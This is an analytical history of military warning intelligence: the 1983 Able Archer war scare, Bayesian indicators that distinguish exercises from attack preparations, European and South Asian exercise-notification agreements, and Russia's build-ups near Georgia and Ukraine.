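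The Board concluded that Soviet leaders had come to fear an American nuclear first strike, perhaps under cover of a routine exercise. Its evidence included longer military service, calls on reservists, and an end to army help with the harvest, a step last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The KGB had also told its officers abroad to look urgently for signs that a nuclear attack was being prepared, an effort known by the Russian initials RYaN. According to Jones and colleagues' summary of the report, a computer model weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors, and put Soviet power by 1984 at only 45 per cent of American power. The model assessed these indicators by calculation rather than human judgment, and the KGB meant it to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that striking first might make sense.

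During Able Archer, the Pact flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier exercises. It put Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November it suspended all flying except intelligence missions. The Board thought this was probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. But the suspension began three days before the exercise. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a US Air Force report to correct an earlier account that had the exercise starting on 2 November. The Soviets must therefore have been reacting to the lead-up to the exercise, or have stopped flying partly for some other reason.

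Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the American alert level. The Board thought his decision was correct but lucky, because nobody had told the officers in charge how Soviet thinking might have changed. If he had raised it, Soviet commanders who were already suspicious of the exercise would have seen real aircraft preparing for war.

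The Board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and weigh both how likely it was and how much damage they would do by wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 they might reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation, but they should still have advised caution, because dismissing a genuine fear would have done far more damage than mistaking propaganda for fear. The Board was applying the reasoning behind a low alert threshold to an opponent's fear instead of an opponent's attack.

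### The case that there was no scare

Drawing on archives across the former Warsaw Pact, Miles argues that no Soviet leader thought Able Archer was cover for an attack or considered striking first. He describes RYaN as a research and development project that was nowhere near operational in November 1983, and says the Pact watched the exercise calmly. The historians Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, among others, had already doubted the story of a war scare. Jones and colleagues' work also gives this view some support, since it describes Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, as sceptical that the Soviet computer plans would ever work.

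Miles also quotes Andropov's private remarks. In July 1981, while still head of the KGB, Andropov told the East German security chief that the Americans wanted military superiority but not a war: "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them." In June 1983 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation. The 1981 remark is poor evidence of what Andropov thought two years later, when he was ill and relations had worsened. The Harriman remark is closer in time, and a leader who feared miscalculation could have worried about an exercise without believing that it hid an attack.

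Miles accepts that some Western officials sincerely believed in the danger and that Western documents support them, but he thinks they were wrong. The archives of Moscow's allies are good evidence on this, because Moscow would have had to prepare its allies for a war on their territory. However, these archives show only what Moscow chose to share. The Board could read American intelligence on what Soviet units did, but it relied partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, for what Soviet leaders believed.

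The debate continued after the State Department's historians released more documents in February 2021. In *Apocalypse Averted*, Kaplan (2021) read the documents as proof that the two powers came closer to nuclear war than historians had known, and wrote that top Soviet leaders thought the exercise was real. Miles restated his case the next month in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). Torigian (2021) began *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, with other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, such as Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

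Much of the disagreement comes from treating an alert as proof that the Soviets expected an attack. A commander with a low alert threshold may arm some aircraft without expecting one. The helicopter flights and the alert are good evidence that some Soviet officers thought the exercise might be cover for an attack, but there is little evidence that Kremlin leaders expected one in November 1983. Even the Board wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned". A local precaution could still have been dangerous if the Americans had responded to it.

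Able Archer was a yearly exercise, but in 1983 it alerted Soviet observers instead of conditioning them to ignore it. They knew its usual pattern from earlier years, and when NATO changed its procedures in a tense year, they sent more aircraft to observe it. The officers who planned the changes knew that the exercise was harmless and wanted it to be realistic. The Board recommended, among other things, that the United States review how it managed its exercises.

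## Indicators that separate an exercise from preparations for attack

In November 1983 Soviet officers had to decide whether a NATO exercise that they saw every year had become preparation for an attack. Most indicators, such as tanks near a border, accompany exercises as well as attacks, so seeing them should change the estimate of danger very little. A sign is useful only if it appears more often before attacks than in exercises. Suppose armies set up field hospitals before 60 per cent of attacks and in 6 per cent of exercises. Field hospitals are then ten times as likely before an attack as in an exercise. Statisticians call this figure the sign's likelihood ratio, and a discriminating indicator is one with a high ratio.

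### Working out the odds

Bayes' theorem shows how much a new sign should change the estimated probability of attack. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes the version that he and other CIA analysts tested on warning problems. To get the new odds of attack, they multiplied the previous odds by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if an attack is coming than if it isn't.

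Suppose a build-up has a 3 per cent chance of ending in an attack, which is odds of 3 to 97. Field hospitals appear, with a ratio of 10, and the odds become 30 to 97, or about 24 per cent. The army then takes trucks from civilian firms. If that is also ten times likelier before an attack, and independent of the first sign, the odds become 300 to 97, or about 76 per cent. The same sum looks like this for 10,000 imaginary build-ups:

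| What observers see | Attacks | Exercises | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops near the border | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |
| Field hospitals as well | 180 | 582 | 24% |
| Field hospitals and civilian trucks | 108 | 35 | 76% |

Three in four build-ups that show the first sign are still exercises. Whether to act on that sign depends on the alert threshold. If the chance of attack starts at 3 per cent, a government that will disperse its aircraft at a 1 in 20 chance needs only a sign that is 1.7 times as likely before an attack as in an exercise. A government that will call up its reserves only when attack is more likely than not needs to see both hospitals and trucks.

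Conditioning lowers the observer's initial estimate of the chance of attack. If years of harmless exercises have reduced that estimate from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, hospitals and trucks together raise it to only 23 per cent. The evidence is as strong as before, but the observer's confidence in the routine offsets most of its effect.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If no hospitals appear, a 3 per cent probability of attack falls to a little over 1 per cent, but only if collectors would have seen any that were there. Grabo warns analysts not to confuse something that has not happened with something nobody was able to check.

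### Signs that come together

The last row of the table assumes that civilian trucks are as rare in exercises with field hospitals as in exercises generally. They probably are not, because an army practising supply in the field will want both. If half the exercises with hospitals also bring in civilian trucks, 291 exercises show both signs instead of 35. The chance of attack when both signs appear is then 27 per cent, hardly more than with hospitals alone.

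Counting overlapping evidence as separate can turn weak signs into an alarm. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives the example of an analyst who sees a 10 per cent chance that Israel will attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent likely if it is not, so the estimate rises to 12 per cent. If the minister made the remark on ten different days and the analyst counted each instance as new evidence, the estimate would reach 48 per cent.

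The harmless explanations can also change during a crisis. Zlotnick suggests a likelihood ratio of 2 for troops moving to a border. But once a large country has spent weeks threatening a small neighbour, the analyst no longer believes the troops are on a routine exercise and is choosing between an invasion and a bluff. Both involve moving troops, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the deployment barely changes the estimated probability of an invasion, even if it looks damning afterwards.

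American analysts had this problem with Czechoslovakia in 1968. Grabo thought the supply build-up should have convinced them that the Soviet Union was preparing to invade. An observer could, with some difficulty, explain the Soviet divisions around the country as pressure on Dubček, but she saw no conceivable need for the supplies except an invasion.

### Where the ratios come from

Analysts can sometimes measure how much more often a sign appears in one case than in another. Schweitzer describes how analysts identified military units in photographs. They might expect to see ten tanks together in 90 per cent of motorized rifle battalions but only 10 per cent of infantry units. They began with experts' guesses and later added a study of known units. Nobody has a comparable collection of attacks, since few armies have attacked the same neighbour more than once or twice, so the figures used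 for warning are what Schweitzer calls "educated guesses".

In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk reports a live trial of the method. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Six senior CIA analysts put the chance at between 20 and 85 per cent. Raising the lowest estimate to the highest would take a sign 23 times more likely before an attack than without one, so initial disagreement can matter more than strong evidence later.

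Each week in September, the analysts listed events that had influenced them, such as the absence of a Soviet reserve call-up. They estimated how likely each event would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. For five of the six analysts, the calculated chance of war stayed below the analyst's direct estimate, and no war came. This is weak evidence for the method, because any method that gave lower estimates would have looked better that month.

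Fisk makes a smaller claim for the trial, that it recorded why the analysts disagreed. One had treated a visit to Peking by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as irrelevant, while another took it as strong evidence against war. Analysts could still adjust the figures, and in later studies Schweitzer noticed that they had a slight tendency to want to manipulate the results when they disliked the direction these were taking. Grabo cares little whether the final figure is 65 or 75 per cent. She thinks the method is useful because it makes analysts examine each report and ask whether it fits war better than peace.

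### Preparations that an exercise does not need

To find signs with high ratios, Grabo would ask how often a step has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war. The rare steps tend to be expensive or have no use in training.

**Ammunition.** Troops on exercise mostly fire blanks, with some live rounds on a range. Issuing every unit its full battle load is dangerous, and someone has to collect and count it afterwards. An exercise also has little use for large stocks near the border. But units can receive their battle loads long before an attack. One Soviet regiment reportedly received its load on 9 May 1968, more than three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and then had to give it back.

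Grabo thinks medical support may differ more between peace and war than any other kind of supply. An exercise causes a few injuries, such as broken legs, but an army expecting battle needs field hospitals, extra surgeons, evacuation transport and large stocks of drugs. Hospitals at home may run short as a result. Heavy purchases of malaria drugs can even suggest where the troops are going. Blood is an especially strong indicator because it keeps for only weeks. Reports of blood supplies near Ukraine alarmed American officials in early 2022.

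Both exercises and attacks use fuel, so the amount stockpiled matters more than the presence of stocks. Attackers build up more than any exercise would burn, and may empty depots far to the rear to equip reserve units. They also expect the enemy to bomb their roads and railways, which does not happen in an exercise, so stacks of rails, emergency bridges and bulldozers along a supply route are strong signs of a planned attack.

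**Specialists and civilian trucks.** Armies keep many of their drivers, mechanics and doctors in the reserves, and calling them up takes them from other work. In 1968 the Soviet Union took trucks and drivers from farms at the height of the harvest. Grabo also lists the assignment of interpreters and interrogators to front-line units as an indicator, because an exercise has no prisoners to question.

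**Mines.** An attacking army must first open lanes through its own minefields. Engineers can train by clearing dummy mines on a practice ground, but clearing real ones at the border weakens the army's own defences, so an army that is only exercising has little reason to do it.

**Leave and families.** Cancelled leave shows that commanders want every soldier, but they may want them for a large exercise. Sending soldiers' families away from their bases is stronger evidence because it suggests fear of retaliation, as with the Soviet families who left Syria in October 1973. But an army that expects to be attacked would also send families away. Grabo therefore considers defensive steps, such as shelters and evacuations, together with the forces nearby. If a large attacking force is also growing, these steps are probably part of the plan to attack.

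Armies have peacetime headquarters for training and administration, and others for war. Turning a military district into a field army, or moving staffs to alternate command posts across the country, disrupts ordinary business. Both sides took steps of this kind during Able Archer and neither attacked, so Grabo goes too far in saying that such steps, and the release of nuclear weapons to commanders, can only mean preparation for an offensive.

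**Place and time.** Most exercises take place some distance behind the frontier, where there is room to train and less risk of an incident. If troops move beyond the announced area or stay after the announced date, the exercise no longer explains their presence. Keeping reservists is especially hard to explain. If the law allows a peacetime call-up of three months and they are still in uniform in the fourth, the government may have passed a secret wartime decree. But the Šumava exercise overran its area and dates because Moscow wanted to frighten Prague, so an overrun can also be meant as a threat.

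Indicator lists often include both unusually heavy training and a sudden end to training, which puzzles people who use them. Grabo explains that the two happen at different times. Troops train hard for a particular operation weeks, months or even years beforehand. When a real alert begins, commanders cancel routine training and bring units back from distant ranges, so apparent quiet can be a bad sign. She adds that an exercise already under way is mildly reassuring, because it ties up troops and uses supplies. That holds only if the exercise is genuine. Egypt used the Tahrir 41 exercise as cover and attacked on its sixth day.

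### Waiting for every unit

Even good indicators may reach leaders late because analysts want proof before they change an entry in the order of battle, the list of an enemy's units with their strength, equipment and location. Ideally, they want the unit's number and evidence that it has left its old base. This standard works well in peacetime, when a mistake or a delay does little harm.

In the summer of 1950, reports described troop trains running north through China day and night. Warning analysts wanted to report a major build-up in Manchuria, on the Korean border, but the order-of-battle specialists would not agree because they could not say which units had moved. Grabo thinks their refusal delayed the warning by at least six weeks. During the Hungarian revolt of 1956, the specialists rejected evidence that Soviet troops were arriving through Romania. They accepted one of the divisions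 about six months later, after someone identified its number. By early August 1968, 11 or 12 Soviet divisions were in Poland instead of the usual two, more than even the warning analysts would have believed.

She wants supervisors to hear both groups and not let the specialists veto a report. Likelihood ratios support this. If travellers report a field hospital half the time when there is one, and one time in twenty when there is none, their report has a ratio of about 4 instead of 10. It still raises a 3 per cent chance of attack to 11 per cent. An analyst who waits for confirmation is treating the ratio as 1, which leaves the estimate at 3 per cent.

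It is hard to judge how reliable the travellers are. Zlotnick points out that analysts find a report harder to believe when they already doubt what it implies. In 1962, some dismissed Cuban refugees' accounts of missiles because they could not imagine Moscow sending any.

### Hiding the signs and staging them

An exercise may include many of the preparations for war. Grabo holds that armies almost never rehearse all of them in full force, but a serious army does practise moving fuel, treating casualties and repairing tanks. If field hospitals appeared in 30 per cent of exercises instead of 6 per cent, they would be only twice as likely before an attack as in an exercise, rather than ten times, and seeing them would raise a 3 per cent chance of attack only to about 6 per cent. Better training therefore makes an army's exercises harder to tell from preparations for attack, even if nobody intends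 to deceive.

States can also fake indicators. Commanders have announced leave just before an attack, and sometimes issued real passes for a day or so. A state that wants to frighten its neighbour can set up hospitals it has no plan to use. States can hide real movements too. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and whole missile regiments towards Cuba without even a rumour of their movement inside the Soviet Union reaching the West. Probability calculations may not help against a deceiver, and Grabo suspects they could make matters worse. An analyst who sees through a deception must reject a large body of apparently reliable evidence, which is hard to do by adjusting the odds one report at a time.

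The small last steps before an attack are easy to conceal, and many attacks begin near dawn partly because darkness hides the final move forward. Grabo recalls no case in which analysts could clearly tell that an attacker had finished preparing its supplies. Observers may therefore see a lull shortly before the attack, after the large movements have ended. If they treat this lull as evidence of peace, they will lower their estimate of the chance of attack just before it comes.

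Long lists also cause trouble because people count the ticks. Ten independent signs that are each 1.2 times as likely before an attack as otherwise have a combined ratio of about 6, less than that of field hospitals alone. A ticked item may also go out of date, as the May ammunition issue did. According to Grabo, most collectors leave the list in the safe. She prefers to give them short lists of things to look for in a particular city, and to have analysts keep a chronology that records each event under the date it happened.

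### Comparing an exercise with earlier ones

A chronology of an army's exercises helps analysts compare each one with earlier ones by number of troops, units involved, distance from the border, length of stay and supplies brought. A departure from the pattern deserves attention even if it is not on any list of warning indicators.

The record of past exercises also shows how often a sign appears in harmless ones, but a short record supports only a modest likelihood ratio. Suppose nine autumn exercises have passed without a field hospital. The 1/(*n*+2) rule gives a 1 in 11 chance of seeing one at the next harmless exercise. If field hospitals precede 60 per cent of attacks, their likelihood ratio is about 7, however sure the analyst feels that no ordinary exercise would include them.

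The comparison fails if the opponent has shaped the record. Each time Egypt called up reservists and sent them home, or moved bridging convoys to the canal and back, it made those signs more common in quiet times and so weaker evidence of an attack. Analysts can guard against a shifting baseline by comparing the latest exercise with the earliest one as well as the previous one.

Analysts who suspect conditioning should give most weight to the signs that would be most expensive to repeat. An army can easily drive convoys back and forth or let soldiers swim in a canal, but taking trucks from the harvest every year or replacing stocks of blood every few weeks would soon cost almost as much as preparing for war. Regular troops who are already in place, as Egypt's were, may show very few of these expensive signs.

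## Agreements to announce and observe military exercises

States can also create a discriminating indicator by agreement. If every army in a region announces its large exercises weeks ahead, keeps them within set limits and lets foreign officers watch, a large force that gathers without notice stands out. Diplomats call these agreed steps, which are meant to show that military activity is harmless, confidence-building measures. European governments began adopting them in 1975 and tightened them in the 1980s, partly out of fear that the Warsaw Pact would turn an exercise into an attack.

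The value of a notice depends on how reliably peaceful armies send one and how often attackers send one too. The figures below use the same 3 per cent starting chance of attack as the field hospital example.

| Harmless exercises announced | Attacks announced as exercises | Chance of attack if there is no notice | Chance of attack if there is a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 24% | 2% |
| 70% | 50% | 5% | 2% |
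| 95% | 95% | 3% | 3% |

If armies announce 95 per cent of their harmless exercises and attackers announce half of their build-ups, a build-up before an attack is ten times as likely to be unannounced as a harmless exercise. If armies become careless and announce only 70 per cent of their exercises, it is less than twice as likely, and a missing notice is hardly a warning. If attackers announce their build-ups as often as other armies announce exercises, neither a notice nor its absence helps to distinguish an attack from an exercise.

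### Helsinki and Stockholm

The first rules were part of the Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed in August 1975. Governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. They could invite foreign observers but had no right to inspect each other's manoeuvres. The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking the agreement by giving inadequate notice of Zapad-81, a very large exercise held in 1981.

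Negotiators met in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Able Archer, to work out a stricter agreement. According to the short history of the talks in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), NATO wanted 45 days' notice and much lower thresholds, while the Soviet Union preferred general declarations. A useful agreement became possible only in the late summer of 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections on its own territory. The last dispute was over the size of exercise that would require notice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO accepted higher figures than it wanted, though its military advisers did not expect this to matter much. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September to meet their deadline and adopted the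 text on the 22nd.

The *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), required governments to give 42 days' notice of any field exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also had to give this notice before moving a force of that size into Europe or concentrating one there. The notice had to state the purpose, the dates and area of each phase, and the numbers of troops, tanks and guns.

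If an exercise involved 17,000 troops or more, the host had to invite two observers from each of the other signatories. It briefed them daily, lent them binoculars, and let them see the main combat units and talk to some commanders, but it chose the programme and could keep them out of restricted sites.

Inspections gave foreign officers more freedom. A government that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a specific area. The other government had to answer within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours of the request, and it could not delay by disputing the reasons. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to examine the area by land or air. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. In a statement annexed to the document, the signatories promised not to use their alliances to get around the inspection system, presumably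 because a friendly state could otherwise use up the quota.

Governments also exchanged calendars of the next year's exercises by 15 November each year. They could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one with more than 75,000 unless they had announced it two years ahead. A state could still accustom its neighbours to large manoeuvres, but it had to announce them in advance.

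If these rules had applied during the Soviet build-up around Czechoslovakia in 1968, other governments could have asked to inspect the assembly areas in Poland and East Germany during the rear services exercise, and a refusal would have been an open breach. That would probably have made the quiet after the Bratislava agreement harder to trust. But American analysts could not have learned from an inspection whether Moscow would use the assembled force.

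*Accord at Stockholm*, a contemporary article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more hopeful. It argued that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without facing prompt questions and a mandatory inspection, which reduced the "remote but still significant" risk of surprise attack. The rules do make a surprise attack riskier for the attacker, who must either submit to inspection or draw attention by refusing it.

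### The Vienna Document

In 1990 the same group of states included the Stockholm rules in the Vienna Document and added a yearly exchange of data on their forces. They updated the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes the last update as the end of an 11-year deadlock, though the thresholds for exercises had not changed since the 1990s.

| Rules | Notice required for | Days of notice | Observers | Inspections |
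|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 | Voluntary | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each state |
| Vienna, 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | As at Stockholm |
| Vienna, 1992 to 2011 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | As at Stockholm |

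From 1994, states also had to give notice of exercises involving large numbers of armoured vehicles or guns, and each could hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three years.

The Vienna Document also has a procedure for asking about unannounced activity. *Coping with Uncertainty*, Pál Dunay's essay for the OSCE Yearbook, traces its first decade (Dunay, 2001). If a government sees unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activity by forces outside their peacetime locations, it can demand an explanation. The other government must reply within 48 hours, and every member state receives copies of the question and the answer. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the government that asked can call a meeting with the other state alone or with all the members. The meeting must take place within another 48 hours, but it cannot impose a penalty.

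Austria, Italy and Hungary used the procedure against Yugoslavia in 1991, as that country broke up. Austria and Italy called meetings of all the members. Hungary, whose airspace Yugoslav aircraft kept violating, chose bilateral talks with Belgrade so that it could still call a full meeting if the flights continued. Dunay remarks that calling the same meeting repeatedly is diplomatically awkward. This seriously weakens the procedure as a defence against conditioning, because a country whose neighbour exercises on the border every few months would have to limit how often it raised questions, much as the forecasters in 1969 stopped repeating their warning about Laos.

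The procedure then went unused until April 1999, when Belarus questioned seven countries about NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Britain, Italy and Macedonia missed the deadline, and Bosnia did not answer. None of them was about to attack Belarus, so a late reply does not by itself show that an attack is coming.

Dunay's main criticism is that the diplomats who designed the procedure assumed war would come from confusion or a local crisis, not from a government that had planned it. Awkward questions will not change the mind of a government that has already decided to attack, but how it answers may reveal something.

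### Staying under the threshold

A government can fully comply with the notice rules and still tell its neighbours very little. The simplest way is to order a snap exercise, which the troops themselves do not expect. The Stockholm negotiators exempted snap exercises from the 42 days' notice because announcing a test of readiness in advance would defeat its purpose. The government does not have to announce the exercise until it begins, and need not invite observers if it lasts 72 hours or less. The Vienna Document kept this exemption.

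American agencies estimated in 1978 that the Warsaw Pact could prepare an attack by about 40 divisions in four days, so if the first observers had come after 72 hours, they might have arrived only a day before the attack could begin. An inspection team could arrive sooner if a government requested one immediately. The size limits may not help either, because they apply to exercises "subject to prior notification", and a government can argue that a snap exercise is not one of these.

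Russia revived large snap exercises in 2013. On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered one with about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, including areas near Ukraine. The next day, armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. The exercise gave Ukraine's government a second danger to watch, though it did not hide the seizure. Ukraine invited unarmed foreign military observers under the Vienna Document, but armed men turned them back at the entrance to Crimea. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, 27 states took part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine up to October that year, while 11 states took part in only five to Russia.

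A government can also stay below the thresholds by dividing an exercise. The rules apply to a "single activity" under a "single operational command", so it can give linked manoeuvres their own names and commanders and count each one separately. The best-known dispute of this kind was over Zapad 2017, which Russia and Belarus held in September 2017. They declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the number at which they would have had to invite observers. Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke beforehand of more than 100,000. Later estimates were mostly lower but still several times the official figure. Much of the difference came from other Russian exercises held at the same time, from the Arctic to Kaliningrad, which Western analysts counted and Moscow did not.

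Belarus invited some neighbours to watch anyway. Several Western and Ukrainian officials had feared that Russian troops would stay in Belarus, but the troops went home. Western governments had seen a doubtful troop count and a false alarm, and each made the next exercise harder to judge. A declared figure just under the threshold had become normal, so it no longer helped distinguish an exercise from an attack.

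Russia was not the first country to size its exercises around the reporting thresholds. Warsaw Pact officers complained that the West German army had cut its divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops as the Stockholm rules took effect. The army scheduled four exercises above the 13,000-troop threshold for 1987, down from seven the year before. Smaller exercises are less threatening, so the rules may have been working as intended, but the reductions also gave the Warsaw Pact fewer notices and fewer chances to observe.

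### The requests of February 2022

In January 2022, with a large Russian force around Ukraine, Russia stopped accepting Vienna Document inspections, citing the pandemic. The excuse was plausible because the pandemic had disrupted travel everywhere, but the refusal came when inspectors would have been most useful.

On 11 February Ukraine used the procedure for unusual activity to ask Russia to explain its troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, and on 13 February Ukraine called for a meeting. The Baltic states had asked similar questions of Belarus, where Russian troops had arrived for a joint exercise. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the threshold for notice. NATO had estimated that Russia was sending up to 30,000 troops there, more than three times that threshold.

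Russia invaded on 24 February, 13 days after Ukraine's request. The procedure removed a harmless explanation for the troops, although it gave other governments no new facts about them, since they were already visible in satellite photographs. A government that is really holding an exercise can easily end suspicion by sending a few pages of dates and unit names, so its silence suggests that it has no credible story or does not care whether others are alarmed. Intimidation could also explain the silence, as it explains much of Moscow's conduct before the Šumava exercise.

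### What remains of the Vienna Document

The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) reports that Russia permanently stopped implementing the document in March 2022. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Russia refused in a letter of 16 January 2023 to take part in the yearly exchange of data. Russia has not formally renounced the document, which remains politically binding on all 57 OSCE states.

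Alexander Graef, an arms control researcher at the University of Hamburg, writes in *From crisis to strategy* (2025) that Ukraine has also stopped exchanging data, and that Western governments have ruled out inspections in Russia and Belarus as part of a policy of "no business as usual". During the war, nobody has used the document's procedures for reducing risk.

Russia blames its opponents. In June 2025 Vladimir Kravchenko, a Russian delegate in Vienna, told the other members that Russian data would reach states that were breaking the rules themselves (*Statement by Mr. Vladimir Kravchenko*, 2025). He also accused Western governments of passing on information that a "third party" had used for strikes in Russia. A country at war has reason to keep its units' locations secret, but this cannot explain why Russia ignored Ukraine's question before the war.

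He complained that Estonia, France, Germany and Czechia had not invited Russia to observe certain military activities that year, and that Czechia and Ukraine had not sent Russia their calendars of future exercises. He had an obvious interest in making the list long, but if it is accurate, Russian officers must again judge some NATO exercises without observers present, as their predecessors did in 1983.

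The rest of the system still works. Other OSCE states carry out many inspections and visits, some under bilateral agreements, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Belarus invited all OSCE states to observe its part of the Zapad exercise in September 2025, and by Russia's count officers from 23 countries came. But Russia, whose exercises cause the most worry, takes no part. In 2019 it rejected a modernized text proposed by Germany and 33 other states, and because changes need unanimous consent, the 2011 rules still apply. Graef wants the OSCE to reconsider which exercises should require notice and observers, and he saw neutral Switzerland's 2026 chairmanship of the organization as an opportunity for diplomacy.

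### Brasstacks and the agreement of 1991

India and Pakistan adopted their own rules after an exercise nearly caused a war. In late 1986 India began Brasstacks, an exercise with hundreds of thousands of troops in the Rajasthan desert, opposite the Pakistani province of Sindh. Pakistan could not tell whether India was training or preparing to cut Pakistan in two. It kept its reserve forces in the field after its own winter manoeuvres ended, and in January 1987 it moved some of them to face the Indian state of Punjab. India saw this as a threat and rushed troops to the border. The two armies' operations staffs already had a telephone line, but their calls had not settled the doubts. Talks in early February produced a staged withdrawal.

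India and Pakistan had each responded to a possible exercise with a precaution that looked to the other like preparation for attack. In April 1991 they signed an agreement meant to prevent this from happening again. They must announce air exercises 15 days ahead, divisional exercises 30 days ahead, corps exercises 60 days ahead and army-level exercises 90 days ahead. In major exercises near the border, they must not point the main force towards the other country or build up supplies close by.

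The ban on supplies makes this agreement better designed than the European rules in one respect, because an army can train almost anywhere and facing in any direction, but it cannot carry an attack far without fuel and ammunition near the border. But the agreement lacks Stockholm's observers and inspections, so each side must rely on its own intelligence to check the other.

No exercise has since brought the two countries as close to war as Brasstacks did. The agreement may have helped, but both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which gave them another reason for caution. Their later crises also did not begin with exercises. In 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and Pakistan described them as local militants. In December 2001, India mobilized openly after gunmen attacked its parliament, and nobody mistook the move for an exercise.

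### The US–Soviet agreement of 1989

The United States and the Soviet Union made a much narrower agreement in September 1989. Each would give the other at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year involving heavy bombers. The agreement addressed the fear that a nuclear exercise might hide a real strike, but it did not limit the exercises or provide for observers.

Able Archer 83 would probably have fallen outside both it and the Stockholm rules, because the exercise was run from command posts and involved hardly any troops. A useful notice would have had to describe the new procedures that drew Soviet attention, and NATO had reason to keep those secret. No comparable agreement covers the waters around Taiwan.

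### Early warning or ready cover

Israel already knew the dates and scenario of Egypt's Tahrir 41 exercise, so a formal notice would have told Israeli officers almost nothing new and might have strengthened their belief that the build-up was routine. Critics of these rules can fairly say that a required notice makes an attacker's cover story look official, and that 42 days is ample time to plan around the notice.

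An attacker who announces an exercise commits to details that others can check. The notice gives the number of tanks and the area and end date of each phase. If more tanks arrive or the troops stay longer, observers can report a specific breach, which is easier to take to a minister than general unease. In 1973, an inspector near the Suez Canal might have found bridging equipment that Egyptian convoys had left behind. Egypt could have refused the inspection, but the refusal would also have been a warning.

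Nobody has a good way to measure whether the rules have prevented surprise. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, less than five years after the Stockholm rules took effect, so historians cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the end of the Cold War. Since then, the rules have worked best among governments that have little reason to fear each other. Dunay had noticed this by 2000, when he attributed the declining use of the procedure for unusual activity partly to the growing number of states that no longer threatened their neighbours.

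Notices give false comfort mostly because of how officials interpret them. A notice is easy to send, so it should lower the estimate of danger only a little, far less than an inspection that finds no stocks of fuel or blood. The Stockholm notice covers troops, tanks, guns, helicopters and aircraft sorties, which exercises and attacks both need. It does not require a government to report field hospitals, ammunition or civilian trucks.

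## Russia's build-ups around Ukraine, 2021–2022

When Russian troops gathered near Ukraine in 2021, commercial satellites photographed them and newspapers printed the pictures, so Moscow had to explain a force it could not hide. It called the first build-up, in the spring, a readiness test, and in April it announced that the troops were going home. When a second force gathered in the autumn, the American and British governments concluded that it would attack. The French and German intelligence services and Ukraine's own leaders mostly expected a bluff or a smaller operation, and many of their reasons were unrelated to the spring build-up.

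### An exercise beside Georgia

Russia had already gone to war shortly after an exercise, in Georgia in 2008. On 15 July that year, it began Kavkaz 2008 in the North Caucasus, next to Georgia. Interfax's *Large-scale anti-terrorist exercise begins in North Caucasus* (2008) reported about 8,000 participants. A Russian spokesman said they would also practise peace operations in conflict zones, and mentioned Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Soldiers received cards headed "Soldier, Know Your Probable Enemy!" that listed the Georgian army's strengths and weaknesses.

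The exercise ended on 2 August. On the night of 7 August, after weeks of clashes, Georgia shelled the South Ossetian capital, and the Russian army arrived in far greater strength than Georgia had expected. Georgian leaders had foreseen another of the skirmishes that broke out in South Ossetia nearly every summer, and that pattern probably misled them more than the exercise did. Russia does not seem to have chosen the date, since Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, was at the Olympic Games in Beijing, but its troops had just rehearsed an intervention in a fictional neighbouring country.

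### Equipment that never went home

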